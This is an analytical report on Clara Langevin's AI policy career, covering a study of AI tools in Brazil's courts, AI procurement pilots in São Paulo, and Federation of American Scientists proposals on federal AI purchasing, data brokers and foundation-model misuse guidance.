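# Clara Langevin's career in AI policy, from Brazil to the Federation of American Scientists

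## Education and a first AI study, on Brazil's courts (to 2020)

Clara Langevin is an AI policy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonpartisan US science policy organisation founded in 1945. She works on how governments use, buy and disclose AI systems. According to her FAS staff biography, she previously headed the AI programme at the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Brazil (C4IR Brazil), a World Economic Forum affiliate, where her projects included AI purchasing by public bodies.

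Public procurement is the process by which a government body buys goods or services from outside suppliers. Rules such as open tenders and published criteria exist because the money is public and officials might otherwise overpay or favour a friend. AI makes buying harder because officials may be unable to tell how a product reaches its results, and the supplier may keep the code and the data. The people affected by errors usually had no say in the purchase, and a defendant, unlike a shop's customer, cannot go elsewhere. Much of this holds even when civil servants write the software themselves. A government's own use of AI therefore raises policy questions separate from how it regulates private companies.

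Langevin came to AI policy from international affairs. FAS lists two degrees for her, one from the University of Washington's Jackson School of International Studies and a Master of Public Administration in Development Practice from Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA). The Columbia degree now takes 21 months and includes a team project for an outside client, according to Columbia SIPA's *MPA-DP Program*. FAS, the Brazilian research centre Cetic.br and SwissCognitive's undated profile *Clara Langevin* give no dates for the degrees and name no post before Columbia.

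Her earliest known work on AI, *The Future of AI in the Brazilian Judicial System*, came out of one of these client projects, which Columbia calls capstones. The client was Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ). The partner was the Institute for Technology and Society (ITS Rio), a non-profit research institute in Rio de Janeiro, which published the project in 2020. In a footnote to the Portuguese translation, ITS Rio explains that SIPA students must complete a real consulting project to earn their master's degree.

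The study's English text credits "six Columbia University masters students" without naming them, and acknowledges their adviser, Professor André Corrêa d'Almeida. ITS Rio's publication page, *The Future of AI in The Brazilian Judicial System*, does not name the students either. *Artificial intelligence in the Brazilian Judiciary*, a 2025 article in a Brazilian federal court's journal, lists only "Capstone Team" in its references. A speaker biography of Langevin that Cetic.br posted for a 2021 workshop on survey methods calls her one of the study's authors. This is decent evidence that she was on the team, but it does not identify the other five or show which parts she wrote, so this report attributes the arguments below to the group.

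### Ninety-two courts, many systems

The students started from a backlog of 78 million lawsuits, though elsewhere they put it at 80 million for 2019, or about 4,400 cases for each of the country's 18,000 judges. The Supreme Federal Court alone received 42,000 cases every six months, which would take 22,000 hours to process.

Courts had begun to write their own software separately to cope. Brazil's judiciary has operated independently of the executive and the legislature since the 1988 constitution. *Courting AI* (2026) explains that the CNJ, led by the Supreme Court's chief justice, oversees judicial administration and sets policy across the courts. The CNJ had allowed the 92 courts it oversaw to develop their own AI models, and state courts could also buy AI tools without any central directive. The students found that the CNJ had limited knowledge of which tools the courts were using.

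By April 2020 the team had found ten tools at eight courts, and it warned that the list might be incomplete. The Supreme Federal Court had worked with the University of Brasília on Victor, which picks out patterns in legal documents. At the state court of Alagoas, a tool called Hércules did repetitive sorting, such as identifying requests to freeze assets. The designers of Sócrates, at the Superior Court of Justice, meant it to examine each appeal along with the earlier judgment, find relevant precedents and recommend an action, but a judge would always make the final decision. Nobody the students interviewed knew of a tool that decided cases alone.

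A tool that worked in one court could seldom be used in another, and the students judged the underlying computer systems to be the biggest obstacle. An AI tool written for one platform needed adjusting before it would run on another. In 2013 the CNJ had made its official platform for electronic case files, the Electronic Judicial Process (PJe), mandatory, but several courts refused to switch. Some found rival platforms easier to use. Federal courts, which ran at least eight kinds of case-management system between them, were less satisfied with PJe than with the alternatives because it was slow and sometimes unavailable.

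A federal judge told the team that intellectual property rights discouraged sharing, and that bureaucracy made it difficult for a court to give others a tool it had funded from its own budget. The data was also poor. Many documents at the Supreme Federal Court were scans of paper with stamps, stains and handwriting. Lawyers wrote the name of a single bank in several ways, which makes it hard for software to collect that bank's cases.

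### SINAPSES

The CNJ responded with a shared platform, SINAPSES, which it described as a factory for AI models. Courts could adapt models from the platform and add their own for others to use. Courts without their own programmers would gain the most. The students also thought that such an open-source community could avoid the intellectual property problem.

The state court of Rondônia, in the Amazon region, started work on SINAPSES in 2017 because it was worried about delays, and the CNJ adopted the system nationwide in 2018, according to Lemos (2020) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a column for the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo*. Lemos called this a success story about innovation away from the big cities. The column also called the students' work the most comprehensive Brazilian study so far on AI in the judiciary. ITS Rio, which carries the column on its own site, describes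 the study in much the same words on its publication page, but it is not a neutral judge because it was the project's partner.

The students' account of SINAPSES was less favorable. In spring 2020, two years after the date Lemos gives for national adoption, they still wrote about what the CNJ should do "once SINAPSES is ready for use". It worked only with PJe, so the courts that had rejected PJe could not easily use it, and the team could not determine whether it could run on the main rival system. Some judges had found it hard to navigate and ended up with their own systems.

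### What the students proposed

The first recommendation was that the CNJ adopt common principles for every court, whether or not it used PJe. These covered human oversight, data governance, transparency and accountability, and human rights and safety. Little of this was new, as the students drew openly on the OECD's AI principles, which Brazil had adhered to in 2019. They added some local evidence that the principles were needed. The Supreme Federal Court, for instance, had developed Victor without consulting the lower courts whose data it might use.

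Principles are of little use to a regulator that does not know what it is regulating, and the most concrete proposal dealt with that. The team wrote a questionnaire of 18 questions for a court's technical staff to fill in for each AI tool. It asked:

- what the tool does, why the court wanted it and how far along it is
- whether the court built it, bought it or developed it with an outside body
- who owns the code, and whether the public can inspect it
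- whether it collects or analyses personal data
- whether technical staff, and separately non-technical staff, can explain its inputs, its outputs and the steps between them
- whether anyone has checked the training data for bias or carried out a legal review

The students based their form on Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a structured review of the harms an automated system could cause and how to reduce them. They deliberately kept theirs narrower, aiming to describe "an uncharted algorithmic ecosystem" and leaving out any scoring of harm. This was a sensible first step because the CNJ did not even have a list of the tools, but a court could complete the whole form without the CNJ learning whether its tool was dangerous.

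The students sought a compromise between the CNJ and the courts in their dispute over platforms. They accepted that the CNJ wanted every court on PJe eventually, but urged it to work in the meantime on interoperability, so that different systems could exchange and use each other's data. Their best example was e-CODEX, a European project that lets national justice systems communicate securely through common technical standards while each country keeps its existing software. Brazil could build on its own standard, e-PING, which had been mandatory across the federal executive since 2005. The team also proposed holding regular forums for the courts' AI experts and setting up local laboratories with federal universities. They wanted courts outside PJe to be included in all of these efforts.

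The students wanted courts to monitor their tools by testing them for accuracy, reliability, security, robustness and fair outcomes, and they set out four standard measures of whether a model is right. Suppose a tool searches 1,000 appeals for those that raise a particular legal issue, and 100 of them do. It flags 80 appeals, 60 of them correctly.

- Accuracy is the share of all appeals it sorts correctly. It gets 60 of the relevant ones right and 880 of the others, so accuracy is 94%.
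- Precision is the share of flagged appeals that belong there: 60 out of 80, or 75%.
- Recall is the share of relevant appeals that it finds: 60 out of 100, or 60%.
- The F1 score combines the last two, as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it is about 67%.

A court that looked only at the first number would rate a tool highly even if it missed four in ten relevant appeals. The students left the CNJ to decide how often courts should test their tools and what score a tool must reach before use, though those decisions would have given the scheme its force. They added that a high score means little if the underlying data is wrong. For the system as a whole, they suggested tracking how many courts used AI tools, how often courts reused each other's tools, and whether the backlog shrank.

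The recommendation closest to Langevin's later career concerns private suppliers. Legal technology start-ups were multiplying in Brazil, and the students expected courts to use them eventually, though they found no conclusive evidence on whether any court already had. They advised the CNJ to prepare a framework first, if the constitution allowed it, with open procurement, a clear service contract and compliance with Brazil's data protection law. They cited as models Accelerate Estonia, a programme in which the state funds and oversees start-ups working on public problems, and the British financial regulator's scheme for helping new firms with its rules.

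This part is thin, at little more than a page, and does not cover what a contract should require, for example on access to code or on who answers for errors. Its recommendations also fit together awkwardly. The students asked for open procurement but then suggested a partnership with one company, Jusbrasil, whose free database of court decisions many courts already used. Jusbrasil may well have been the obvious candidate, but a public buyer is supposed to establish that by letting others compete.

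### How far the evidence goes

The project had to fit into Columbia's spring 2020 semester. The team had planned to do most of its fieldwork in Brasília and Rio de Janeiro, but the pandemic prevented the trip, so it relied on desk research and a few interviews. It lists four judges among its interviewees, two from the state court of Acre and two from federal courts of first instance. It also spoke to technical experts at the CNJ and specialists in data protection law. Interviews with four judges can show that a problem exists, but they are weak evidence for claims about 92 courts.

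The team concluded that there was no problem with human oversight or with trust in the tools' output, because judges still made the decisions. Some twenty pages later, however, it reported that some judges were sceptical of AI tools, partly because they could not find out who was accountable for the data, and that some felt unable to rely on the tools fully because the tools still made mistakes. The later passage is more believable because it is based on what judges told the team.

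The students left the CNJ two prototype questionnaires, the mapping one and another with 17 questions about why courts did or did not use AI tools. Their account of the testing is contradictory. The chapter on the mapping questionnaire says they shared it with a sample of court technology chiefs and found it ready for wider use, but the conclusion says they tested both questionnaires only internally and did not send them to the courts. They gave no results from the technology chiefs, so it is safer to go by the conclusion and treat both as drafts not tested with the courts.

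### The CNJ's rules since 2020

The CNJ went on to issue its first directive on AI in the courts, Resolution 332, in 2020. In March 2025, a bulletin from São Paulo's state court, TJSP (2025), reported that the council had approved a new resolution on the subject. This was Resolution 615, which the Oxford survey AI Justice Atlas' *Brazil* describes as detailed guidelines for the judiciary. The students had asked for national principles, but the resolutions don't prove that they influenced the CNJ. Although the council was their client, it also had access to the OECD principles and much other advice at the time.

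The CNJ later planned to put the courts' separate AI projects on one cloud platform, where any participating court could use and modify them, according to *Continuities and disruptions in the National Council of Justice's strategy*. The São Paulo bulletin still listed SINAPSES among the CNJ's platforms in 2025.

There are now far more AI tools to oversee. In *Towards Responsible AI Governance in the Brazilian Judiciary*, Fonseca counts over 100 that the courts have adopted since the early 2020s under Justice 4.0, a CNJ programme. The students listed ten, though they acknowledged that their list was partial. According to the AI Justice Atlas, checking that courts follow the rules remains a challenge.

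## AI purchasing projects at a World Economic Forum affiliate in Brazil

At C4IR Brazil, Langevin worked mainly on buying AI from private suppliers, a minor topic in the courts study. The World Economic Forum, Brazil's federal government and the state of São Paulo set up the centre together, and a state research institute hosted it. It ran from April 2020 to March 2024, according to the World Economic Forum's *C4IR Brazil*. In 2022 its executive committee included members from Meta, Qualcomm and AstraZeneca, so some sellers of technology had a say in a body that advised governments on buying it.

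No source gives the dates when Langevin joined or left C4IR Brasil. The earliest dated record of her there is the centre's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Platform* (2021), slides dated 21 October 2021 that list her as a contact. In May 2022 she was "Project Lead" for AI and machine learning, according to both the World Economic Forum's white paper *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022) and *Sugestões para novo marco regulatório da inteligência artificial* (2022), her submission to a Senate commission on AI law. In undated profiles, SwissCognitive calls her the lead of the centre's AI platform and FAS calls her its head. These more senior-sounding titles could reflect promotions or be different names for the same job. Either way, she ran the AI programme, not the centre, which Marcos Souza headed at the time of an undated Forum video.

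### The toolkit

AI Procurement in a Box is a set of ten guidelines for governments that buy AI. The Forum developed it with the British government, the consultancy Deloitte and the software company Splunk, and published it in June 2020. It came out of a 2018 initiative that involved over 200 people and organisations from government, universities and industry, according to *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023).

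The toolkit is meant to help officials avoid bad purchases and to encourage suppliers to make safer and fairer products. Public purchasing amounts to 13.5% of Brazil's GDP, according to C4IR Brasil, so suppliers might improve their products if public buyers asked them to. This is plausible, but the 2022 white paper acknowledges that the idea needs more evidence.

Under the first guideline, a public body should describe its problem and let suppliers propose solutions, instead of writing a detailed specification. Brazilian practice made this hard. Langevin, Fassio and Pigot wrote in *AI Procurement in a Box*, an article for the Forum's website that shares the toolkit's name, that many officials did not know how to buy innovative products. These officials relied on reverse auctions, in which suppliers compete by bidding the price down. Such auctions work for goods such as office chairs, but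 they are a poor way to compare AI systems that have not been built yet.

In 2021 the centre began testing the guidelines with two public bodies in São Paulo, the underground railway company Metrô and the hospital complex Hospital das Clínicas. Metrô piloted four of the ten guidelines and the hospital piloted three others.

### Metrô's rail monitoring system

Metrô, a company owned by the state of São Paulo, wanted to find worn track before it failed. Cameras on its trains, along with other sensors, would monitor the rails, and image-processing software would help engineers decide what to repair. Track faults cause long delays mainly because crews have to go onto the line. The World Economic Forum white paper reports 1,840 minutes (about 31 hours) of disruption over four years, affecting some 460,000 passengers. Langevin told the Senate commission that replacing parts of the track and trains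 too early had cost an estimated 1.7 million reais in 2020. Neither document gives a price for the system, so it is unclear whether the savings would have covered it.

The May 2022 white paper puts the network's ridership at over 5 million passengers a day, while the article from the same month puts it at 3.7 million. The lower figure matches the weekday averages for 2017 to 2019 in a later presentation by Metrô de São Paulo, but by 2021, when the pilot began, the pandemic had cut the average to about 1.9 million.

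Metrô used a procedure called *encomenda tecnológica*, or technological order, which specialists call pre-commercial procurement. The public body pays for an attempt to develop a new product, service or process, which may fail, whereas in an ordinary tender it buys something that suppliers already know how to make. Brazil's innovation law lets the public body contract for this development directly. Officials often have to justify not using an ordinary tender, which discourages cautious ones from trying the procedure.

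The purchase was to go through these steps:

1. Metrô set out the problem it wanted to solve.
2. Before inviting proposals, it assessed the risks of using AI. Brazil's Federal Court of Auditors already recommended that a technological order include a risk matrix, a table of what could make the project fail. C4IR Brazil wrote an algorithmic impact assessment that fitted into this existing paperwork.
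3. Metrô published the call for proposals on its website together with the assessment, so that suppliers and the public could read both.
4. An independent board of specialists would assess the project's risks and reduce the gap in knowledge between Metrô and its supplier.
5. The chosen supplier would build a prototype and then the working system, while Metrô kept the assessment up to date.

The board is the most interesting of these because a railway company cannot be expected to know when an AI supplier is exaggerating. The white paper says Metrô had created the board, but does not name its members or describe any advice they gave.

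### How the impact assessment works

Like the Columbia students, C4IR Brazil based its form on Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, but it left out the scoring of harm. The score is central to the Canadian original, as Langevin explained to the Senate commission. Officials answer questions about the data, the type of model and the setting where they will use it, and their answers produce a raw risk score. The form then subtracts points for the measures they plan to take against those risks. The result places the project on one of four levels, from brief and reversible effects at level 1 to lasting and irreversible ones at level 4.

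Langevin listed five subjects that an assessment should cover at a minimum:

- the data, including how sensitive and representative it is and whether people consented to its use
- the sector, since health, policing or immigration call for more care than most
- the people affected, how many there are, how badly the system could harm them and how likely that is
- the financial consequences for the government and for society, for example on access to credit or jobs
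- the system's influence on public decisions, including the danger that an agency comes to depend on it

She pointed out that these subjects concern the problem and the buyer's preparation, not the type of AI model. Officials can therefore start before they have chosen a product, when it is still cheap to change plans. She wanted them to update the assessment throughout the purchase and the life of the contract, because a system changes as its data changes. She suggested that Brazil could require such assessments in its new AI law or add them to the risk documents that public buyers already had to prepare.

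Subtracting points for measures that officials intend to take is a weakness, because a public body can lower its score with promises. Regular updates would expose broken promises only if someone outside the project read them.

Langevin and colleagues called Metrô's assessment the first in Brazil. They had an interest in the claim because they had helped create the assessment, though no earlier example is known. The project was also an easy first case. The centre's slides from October 2021 describe it as low in cost and risk, with "minimal ethical concerns", because it used no personal data. It used pictures of rails, so it could not test whether the form would catch a system that treats some people unfairly. The pilot did show that an assessment could fit into a Brazilian purchase without a new law.

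In May 2022 Metrô was still "preparing to buy" the system. There is no public evidence that it ever signed a contract or used the system. A presentation by Metrô de São Paulo with figures up to September 2025 covers several other maintenance projects, including equipment that measures wear on train wheels and an early AI tool for detecting faults at two stations. It does not mention the rail monitoring system, even in its section on predictive maintenance, though a slide presentation can easily leave a project out.

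### The hospital

Hospital das Clínicas, which belongs to the University of São Paulo, is Brazil's largest health complex. It wanted to connect its more than 60 IT systems so that it could use its data for research and eventually for AI. Its main project was a data lake, a central store for raw data from many sources. It also trained staff and created new departments, including one to integrate its systems and a laboratory to develop and test AI models.

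The data lake was unfinished in May 2022, but the hospital had already used it to help train Rad-vid, a model that supports the diagnosis of COVID-19 from lung X-rays. Staff were also writing procedures for removing patients' identities from data and for reviewing the ethics of algorithms the hospital had built or bought. The C4IR Brasil slides also mention a planned marketplace where public and private clinics could obtain algorithms the hospital had checked.

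The World Economic Forum's video page *How hospitals in Brazil are procuring AI for healthcare services* presents the pilot as helping the hospital buy "the right AI product". The white paper describes no purchase and says the pilot's purpose was to document how the hospital prepared for AI. The white paper's account is more credible because it is far more detailed. Much of the credit for the changes therefore belongs to the hospital.

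*Towards Regulatable AI Systems* overstates the evidence from Brazil when it treats pilots there and in Britain as having validated the toolkit's effectiveness. One of the two Brazilian bodies had not yet bought its system, and the other was preparing its data.

FAS also credits Langevin with projects on health care and on precision agriculture, which uses data to manage crops or livestock more exactly. It gives no details of either. The health care project may be the hospital pilot, but no source confirms this.

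### The 2022 white paper

Langevin and Rafael Carvalho de Fassio, a lawyer from São Paulo's State Attorney-General's Office on secondment to the Forum, were the white paper's two lead authors. The centre had already published a Brazilian guide to buying AI in March 2022, with help from an expert group that had 32 members in late 2021. The white paper was for other countries, especially poorer ones, and proposed four additions to the toolkit.

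The first was a "phase zero" before any purchase, in which a public body checks its computer systems, staff, organisation and data. Fassio and Langevin argued that this was needed partly because poorer countries often import AI systems and must retrain them on local data to keep them accurate, but their public bodies may not have that data or anyone able to do the work. They also argued that poor data harms competition, because a government that cannot supply the data to train a model will tend to buy from large companies that have their own, rather than from new firms. They thought it nearly impossible to set one standard for every organisation, so phase zero consists of questions and advice, with no minimum that a buyer must reach. An official under pressure to buy could therefore answer the questions badly and still go ahead.

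Fassio and Langevin's second argument had larger consequences for the toolkit. Purchasing rules do not apply to software that a government writes itself, and most public-sector AI tools were built that way. They drew on *Recomendações de Governança*, a 2020 report by the transparency group Transparência Brasil that catalogued 44 AI tools in the public sector. Public bodies had built at least 33 of them and another five came from partnerships with universities and research institutes, so at most six came from commercial suppliers. In the United States, Engstrom and colleagues had found in *Government by Algorithm* (2020) that federal agencies built 84 AI tools themselves, or 53% of those surveyed. Fassio and Langevin concluded that governments should carry out impact assessments for every AI project, bought or not. They left open whether a separate public body should check the assessments.

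The strongest part of the white paper is its acknowledgment that a toolkit for buyers could have reached only a small part of the AI in Brazil's government, even though the paper was meant to promote the toolkit.

They also warned against relying on a human to catch a system's mistakes. Reviewers may come to trust the software too much, especially when short of time. Others overcorrect, changing results in ways that may be unfair and that nobody can trace in the data. They recommended training reviewers, monitoring their work and making sure they had no incentive to approve everything. They also suggested having people decide a random sample of cases without the software, then comparing their decisions with the automated ones. This test can reveal differences but can't show which decisions are right, so a system that copied biased officials would pass.

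Fassio and Langevin's final proposal was to measure whether the toolkit worked. They grouped their indicators under six headings, from how well officials understood the guidelines to how widely they shared the results. Some indicators are useful, such as whether a contract addresses bias or a model's loss of accuracy as conditions change. Many only count activity, such as workshops, audits or media coverage. None measures whether the AI system improved the service or harmed anyone, so a project could do well on most of them even if it bought a bad product.

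### The 2024 checklist study

Two years later, Zick, Kortz and colleagues from Harvard and University College London examined the toolkit alongside Canada's rules on automated decisions. Their paper, *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024), drew on conversations with officials who had seen these checklists used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They also asked a Harvard laboratory to find ways a supplier could follow the toolkit's wording while defeating its purpose.

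Their main criticism was that the checklists only work for experts. A checklist helps a pilot fly more safely, but it does not enable a passenger to fly the plane. For example, a tool that predicts reoffending could be wrong equally often about black and white defendants but still discriminate, by wrongly rating black defendants as dangerous and white ones as safe. A report on its accuracy would not show this. A supplier might also claim that its model is too complex to explain, and an official without technical knowledge would not know that a simpler model could often do as well.

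Fassio and Langevin had partly anticipated this. They described the shortage of skilled staff and recommended training and shared centres of expertise. Metrô's board was also a way to bring in specialists. But they treated the shortage mainly as a problem for governments to fix before adopting AI. Zick and colleagues doubted that a generalist official could complete the technical checks even with the toolkit's help, and did not expect this to change soon.

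The study also found several ways for AI to escape review. One was building it in-house, which a government attorney called a significant obstacle to using the toolkit in Brazil. The white paper had already raised this problem and proposed a remedy. But it had not covered purchases too small to trigger the normal rules, such as one city's trial of AI cameras to study parking in a heavily policed neighbourhood, or AI included in another product. For example, one agency bought software to help manage welfare claims, and nobody had planned for the AI that decided which cases staff would see first.

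Risk categories also caused trouble. When only "high risk" systems need a full review, agencies often cannot tell whether theirs qualifies, and they have a reason to decide it does not, since a review means more work. The white paper recommended an assessment modelled on Canada's four levels but did not address this problem. It warned that self-assessment might not be enough for high-risk systems and suggested adding outside certification, though it noted that no common standard for certifying ethical AI existed.

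The white paper had also addressed part of the criticism about transparency before it was made. Metrô had put its assessment online, and Fassio and Langevin wanted the public to be able to challenge a system's use. Zick and colleagues went much further, asking for as much information as security and privacy allow about the training data, the model's design and performance, and what monitoring finds after the system is in use. They argued that a public register listing a government's algorithms is not enough without those details, because outsiders need them to spot problems that the experts missed.

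## Joining FAS and proposals on federal AI purchasing

The Federation of American Scientists originally set out to bring scientific evidence to national security questions. It holds that scientists and engineers have an ethical duty to see that their work benefits humanity. It now publishes policy memos and submits written comments when US agencies invite public responses to their draft rules and guidelines.

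FAS describes Langevin as an AI policy specialist on its Emerging Technologies team, where she works on responsible adoption of AI and on guidance about data ethics, transparency and explainability. It does not say when she joined. Her earliest dated work there is a public comment of 28 August 2024, so she had joined by then. C4IR Brazil had closed that March, but she may have left it earlier.

Her staff page summarises that comment and a letter about personal data that agencies buy, both of which she wrote with colleagues. It also summarises a memo about buying AI.

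### Misuse of foundation models

A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many tasks. Officials call it dual-use when it could also help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drafted voluntary guidance for companies that make such models. NIST accepted public comments on the draft until 9 September (NIST, 2024), and Jack Titus and Langevin wrote the FAS response.

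In *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document*, Titus and Langevin (2024) approved of much of the draft, including its advice to estimate a model's dangerous capabilities before building it. They wanted developers to measure marginal risk as well, meaning how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. For example, the marginal risk is small if a model can find a kind of software flaw that a free program already finds. They also wanted developers to consider what other software and sources of information a model can access, since that access may change its capabilities.

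Titus and Langevin found the draft inconsistent about when to stop development. NIST advised developers to "plan to adjust" their strategy if the risk of misuse became unacceptable, but in a passage about model theft it advised them to "adjust or halt further development". Titus and Langevin asked for the stronger wording throughout, and for developers to document how they would decide that a risk had become unmanageable. They also proposed that developers test a model repeatedly while building it and continue only if it met set thresholds. Developers would then release the model in stages, if possible keeping the ability to return to an earlier version.

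The comment points out that thresholds are missing but does not propose any. It says a decision to stop should consider how severe and likely the harm is and whether anyone can reduce it, but does not specify how much danger is too much. It acknowledges that this is hard, citing OpenAI's difficulty in turning the results of a trial on biological risk into a threshold.

NIST's institute released a second draft on 15 January 2025, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). NIST said it had made changes in response to the first round of comments, but there is no public evidence that FAS prompted any of them. FAS was one of several commenters, and the Center for AI Policy saw changes that matched its own earlier suggestions.

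### Personal data that agencies buy

Federal agencies are among the largest customers of data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. In October 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which tells federal agencies how to use and buy AI, asked for advice on these purchases. The White House announced the request in *Protecting Privacy When Federal Agencies Use Commercially Available Information* (2024). Langevin and Karinna Gerhardt, a manager at FAS, replied by letter on 16 December. Langevin had worked on government purchasing before, but of software rather than data.

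Their letter, *FAS Comments on CAI Handling of PII* (2024), described a gap in the rules. The Privacy Act of 1974 covers personal information that agencies collect themselves, but no explicit federal guidance covered information they got from others. Immigration and border agencies had used location data from brokers to track people without warrants. Removing names from a dataset gives limited protection, since gender, birth date and postcode are enough to identify 63% of Americans, according to an estimate in the letter. AI can make it easier to identify people this way.

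Langevin and Gerhardt's first proposal was for the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to vet data brokers. FedRAMP already checks cloud services for the executive branch, with the help of outside auditors. A broker would have to disclose where its data came from, whether people had agreed to its sale, whether they could have it deleted and how the broker had anonymised it. Most of these questions came from Ag Data Transparent, a voluntary certificate for companies that handle farmers' data. Its administrator compares each company's answers with its contracts.

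They also wanted agencies to update their privacy impact assessments at least every three years. These public documents explain how a system handles personal information, and each would have to name the broker and give the licence terms. This would cover data that agencies already held or had bought outside FedRAMP. The letter wrongly says that Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a new assessment every three years. The article calls for a review when the risk changes and sets no interval. They had a better argument for a fixed schedule: agencies already had to update their assessments when new risks appeared, and many did not do so on time.

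Finally, they asked OMB to find out which agencies used privacy-enhancing technologies and to help the others adopt them. One example is differential privacy, which the Census Bureau uses. It adds a controlled amount of random noise to the data so that nobody can tell from published results whether a particular person is included. More noise protects privacy better but makes the results less accurate.

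These measures would have made the trade in data more visible without restricting it much. A broker could pass every check and still sell location data to an agency that then tracked people without a warrant, which was one of the letter's examples. Langevin and Gerhardt mentioned a bill, passed by the House of Representatives but not the Senate, that would have limited what some technology companies could share with the government. They asked only for steps OMB could take without Congress.

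### A guide to buying AI

Langevin's main work on purchasing at FAS is *A National Guidance Platform for AI Acquisition*, a memo in a series of policy ideas for the presidential term that began in 2025. The memo mentions "the incoming Trump Administration", so it was probably written between the November 2024 election and the inauguration on 20 January 2025. Its summary is on her staff page and the text refers to a single author, so she very probably wrote it alone.

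US agencies make most purchases under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the general rulebook for federal contracts. By late 2024 they also had to follow a growing set of guidance on AI, including executive orders, general rules on using AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and their own policies. OMB's memo M-24-18 set requirements for AI contracts, whether an agency bought the AI by itself or as part of a larger product.

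Langevin complained that it was unclear how this guidance fitted the steps of a purchase under the FAR. Officials and suppliers often told her they were unsure when to assess a system's impact and risks. She had already urged Brazil's Senate commission to have such assessments start early.

She made three recommendations:

1. OMB's procurement policy office would lead a working group to list every rule that affects an AI purchase, along with any deadlines. The group would include the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's shared purchasing. It would separate general rules from those of individual agencies and look for gaps, such as who owns the data or how detailed a risk assessment must be.
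2. The group would meet agencies, suppliers, academics and civil society organisations to write non-binding guidance that filled the gaps. They would discuss, for example, who in an agency is responsible for AI risks and what it should tell the public at each stage.
3. OMB's procurement office would work with GSA and the US Digital Service, a team of government technologists, to build a public website that guides officials through a purchase stage by stage. They would keep it up to date and train officials to use it.

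Langevin preferred clarifying existing rules to adding new ones, to avoid burdening agencies further. This made the proposal modest, but it left open her main question of when an agency must assess a system. If the rules do not settle this, a website cannot either, and non-binding guidance lets officials choose a convenient moment. The memo does not suggest when to do the assessment, even though Metrô in São Paulo had done its own before inviting proposals. It also gives no budget or timetable.

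### Brazil's subway map

The website was modelled on CPIN, a Brazilian site that the memo calls the Public Procurement Platform for Innovation. Brazil's Ministry of Development, Industry, Commerce and Services runs it. A public servant answers a questionnaire about what the organisation needs, and the site recommends a way to buy it. It presents each procedure as a line on a subway map and each stage as a stop. The stops explain the buyer's obligations and offer advice on talking to suppliers, assessing risks and writing the contract. Anyone can use CPIN, and it adds no new rules.

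Suppose a US agency wanted software to sort benefit claims by urgency. On an American version of the site, the purchase might go like this:

1. The questionnaire asks whether suitable products are already on sale. They are, so the site recommends an ordinary purchase under the FAR. If the agency had needed outside researchers to develop something new, the site might have suggested an "other transaction" agreement, a type of deal outside the FAR that only some agencies can use.
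2. At the first stop, the agency describes its problem and talks to possible suppliers.
3. At the next, it assesses what could go wrong, such as the software putting an urgent claim at the bottom of the pile. The site shows which OMB rules apply and what the agency must publish.
4. The agency invites bids, using sample contract wording on testing and on who owns the claimants' data.
5. After signing, it checks whether the software stays accurate and adds it to the agency's public list of AI uses.

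The evidence that CPIN works is slight. Brazil's Federal Court of Auditors praised it in 2023, but Langevin gave no figures on how many officials had used it or whether they bought better products as a result. CPIN covers innovative purchases of every kind, but she wanted a US government version to start with AI, where there was political interest, and expand later if it worked.

### AI that skips the usual stages

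A study of city governments supports Langevin's view that officials need help, but it also reveals a large gap in her plan. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not develop AI themselves, so they depended on AI made by others.

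Some employees did not know what to ask suppliers. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the supplier that it might give wrong answers. The cities' usual IT reviews covered matters such as security and compatibility but seldom checked whether a system's predictions were valid. Several employees regretted how they had negotiated a contract, but only after the system had caused harm. A website that showed them these questions at the right stage could have helped.

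But much of the AI never went through those stages. Small purchases escaped the normal rules, as Zick and colleagues had also found, and employees could use free services such as ChatGPT or join a contract that another government had already negotiated. Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025), in *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, add that suppliers increasingly put AI features into products that cities already have under contract. They also describe how Palantir gave New Orleans predictive policing software for free, so the deal avoided the usual checks, and key officials and council members did not know about it. They conclude that most resources for responsible AI purchasing do not apply to most of the AI that governments acquire. They name the World Economic Forum, whose toolkit Langevin had tried out in Brazil, among the groups whose resources focus on the conventional purchasing process.

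Her US proposal has much the same problem. It covers joint purchases and "other transaction" agreements, but does not mention gifts, free tools, small purchases or AI that arrives in an update. Officials who do not realise that an update contains AI would have no reason to visit a website about buying AI.

Three of the cities had set up a separate AI review, which can also cover free and cheap tools. These reviews worked best where the city already had a central purchasing system. An employee of one such city was fairly confident of catching any AI system, while in another city, departments could make small purchases without the IT staff knowing. This suggests that agencies need a mandatory checkpoint as well as a guide.

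Johnson and colleagues found the cities they studied through personal contacts, and large cities were overrepresented. Federal agencies also follow different rules from cities and often have more expertise. Still, the pattern seems to apply to them at least in part. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found cases where companies had introduced AI to agencies that had not set any requirements for it.

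A later FAS memo, Kim and Kesari's *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (2026), relied more on mandatory rules. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, and found that only about 2.4% dealt with fairness or accountability. They wanted states to adopt standard AI clauses and require suppliers to complete a fact sheet about their product before winning or renewing a contract. Unlike Langevin's website, these rules would not depend on officials seeking advice, though they would still miss AI that arrives without a new contract.

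### Federal purchasing since 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced both OMB's memo on using AI and M-24-18, the purchasing memo Langevin had wanted to build into the website, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*. In the new purchasing memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), OMB told agencies to involve officials with different kinds of expertise so that they would find problems early. It also wanted them to buy American-made AI where possible.

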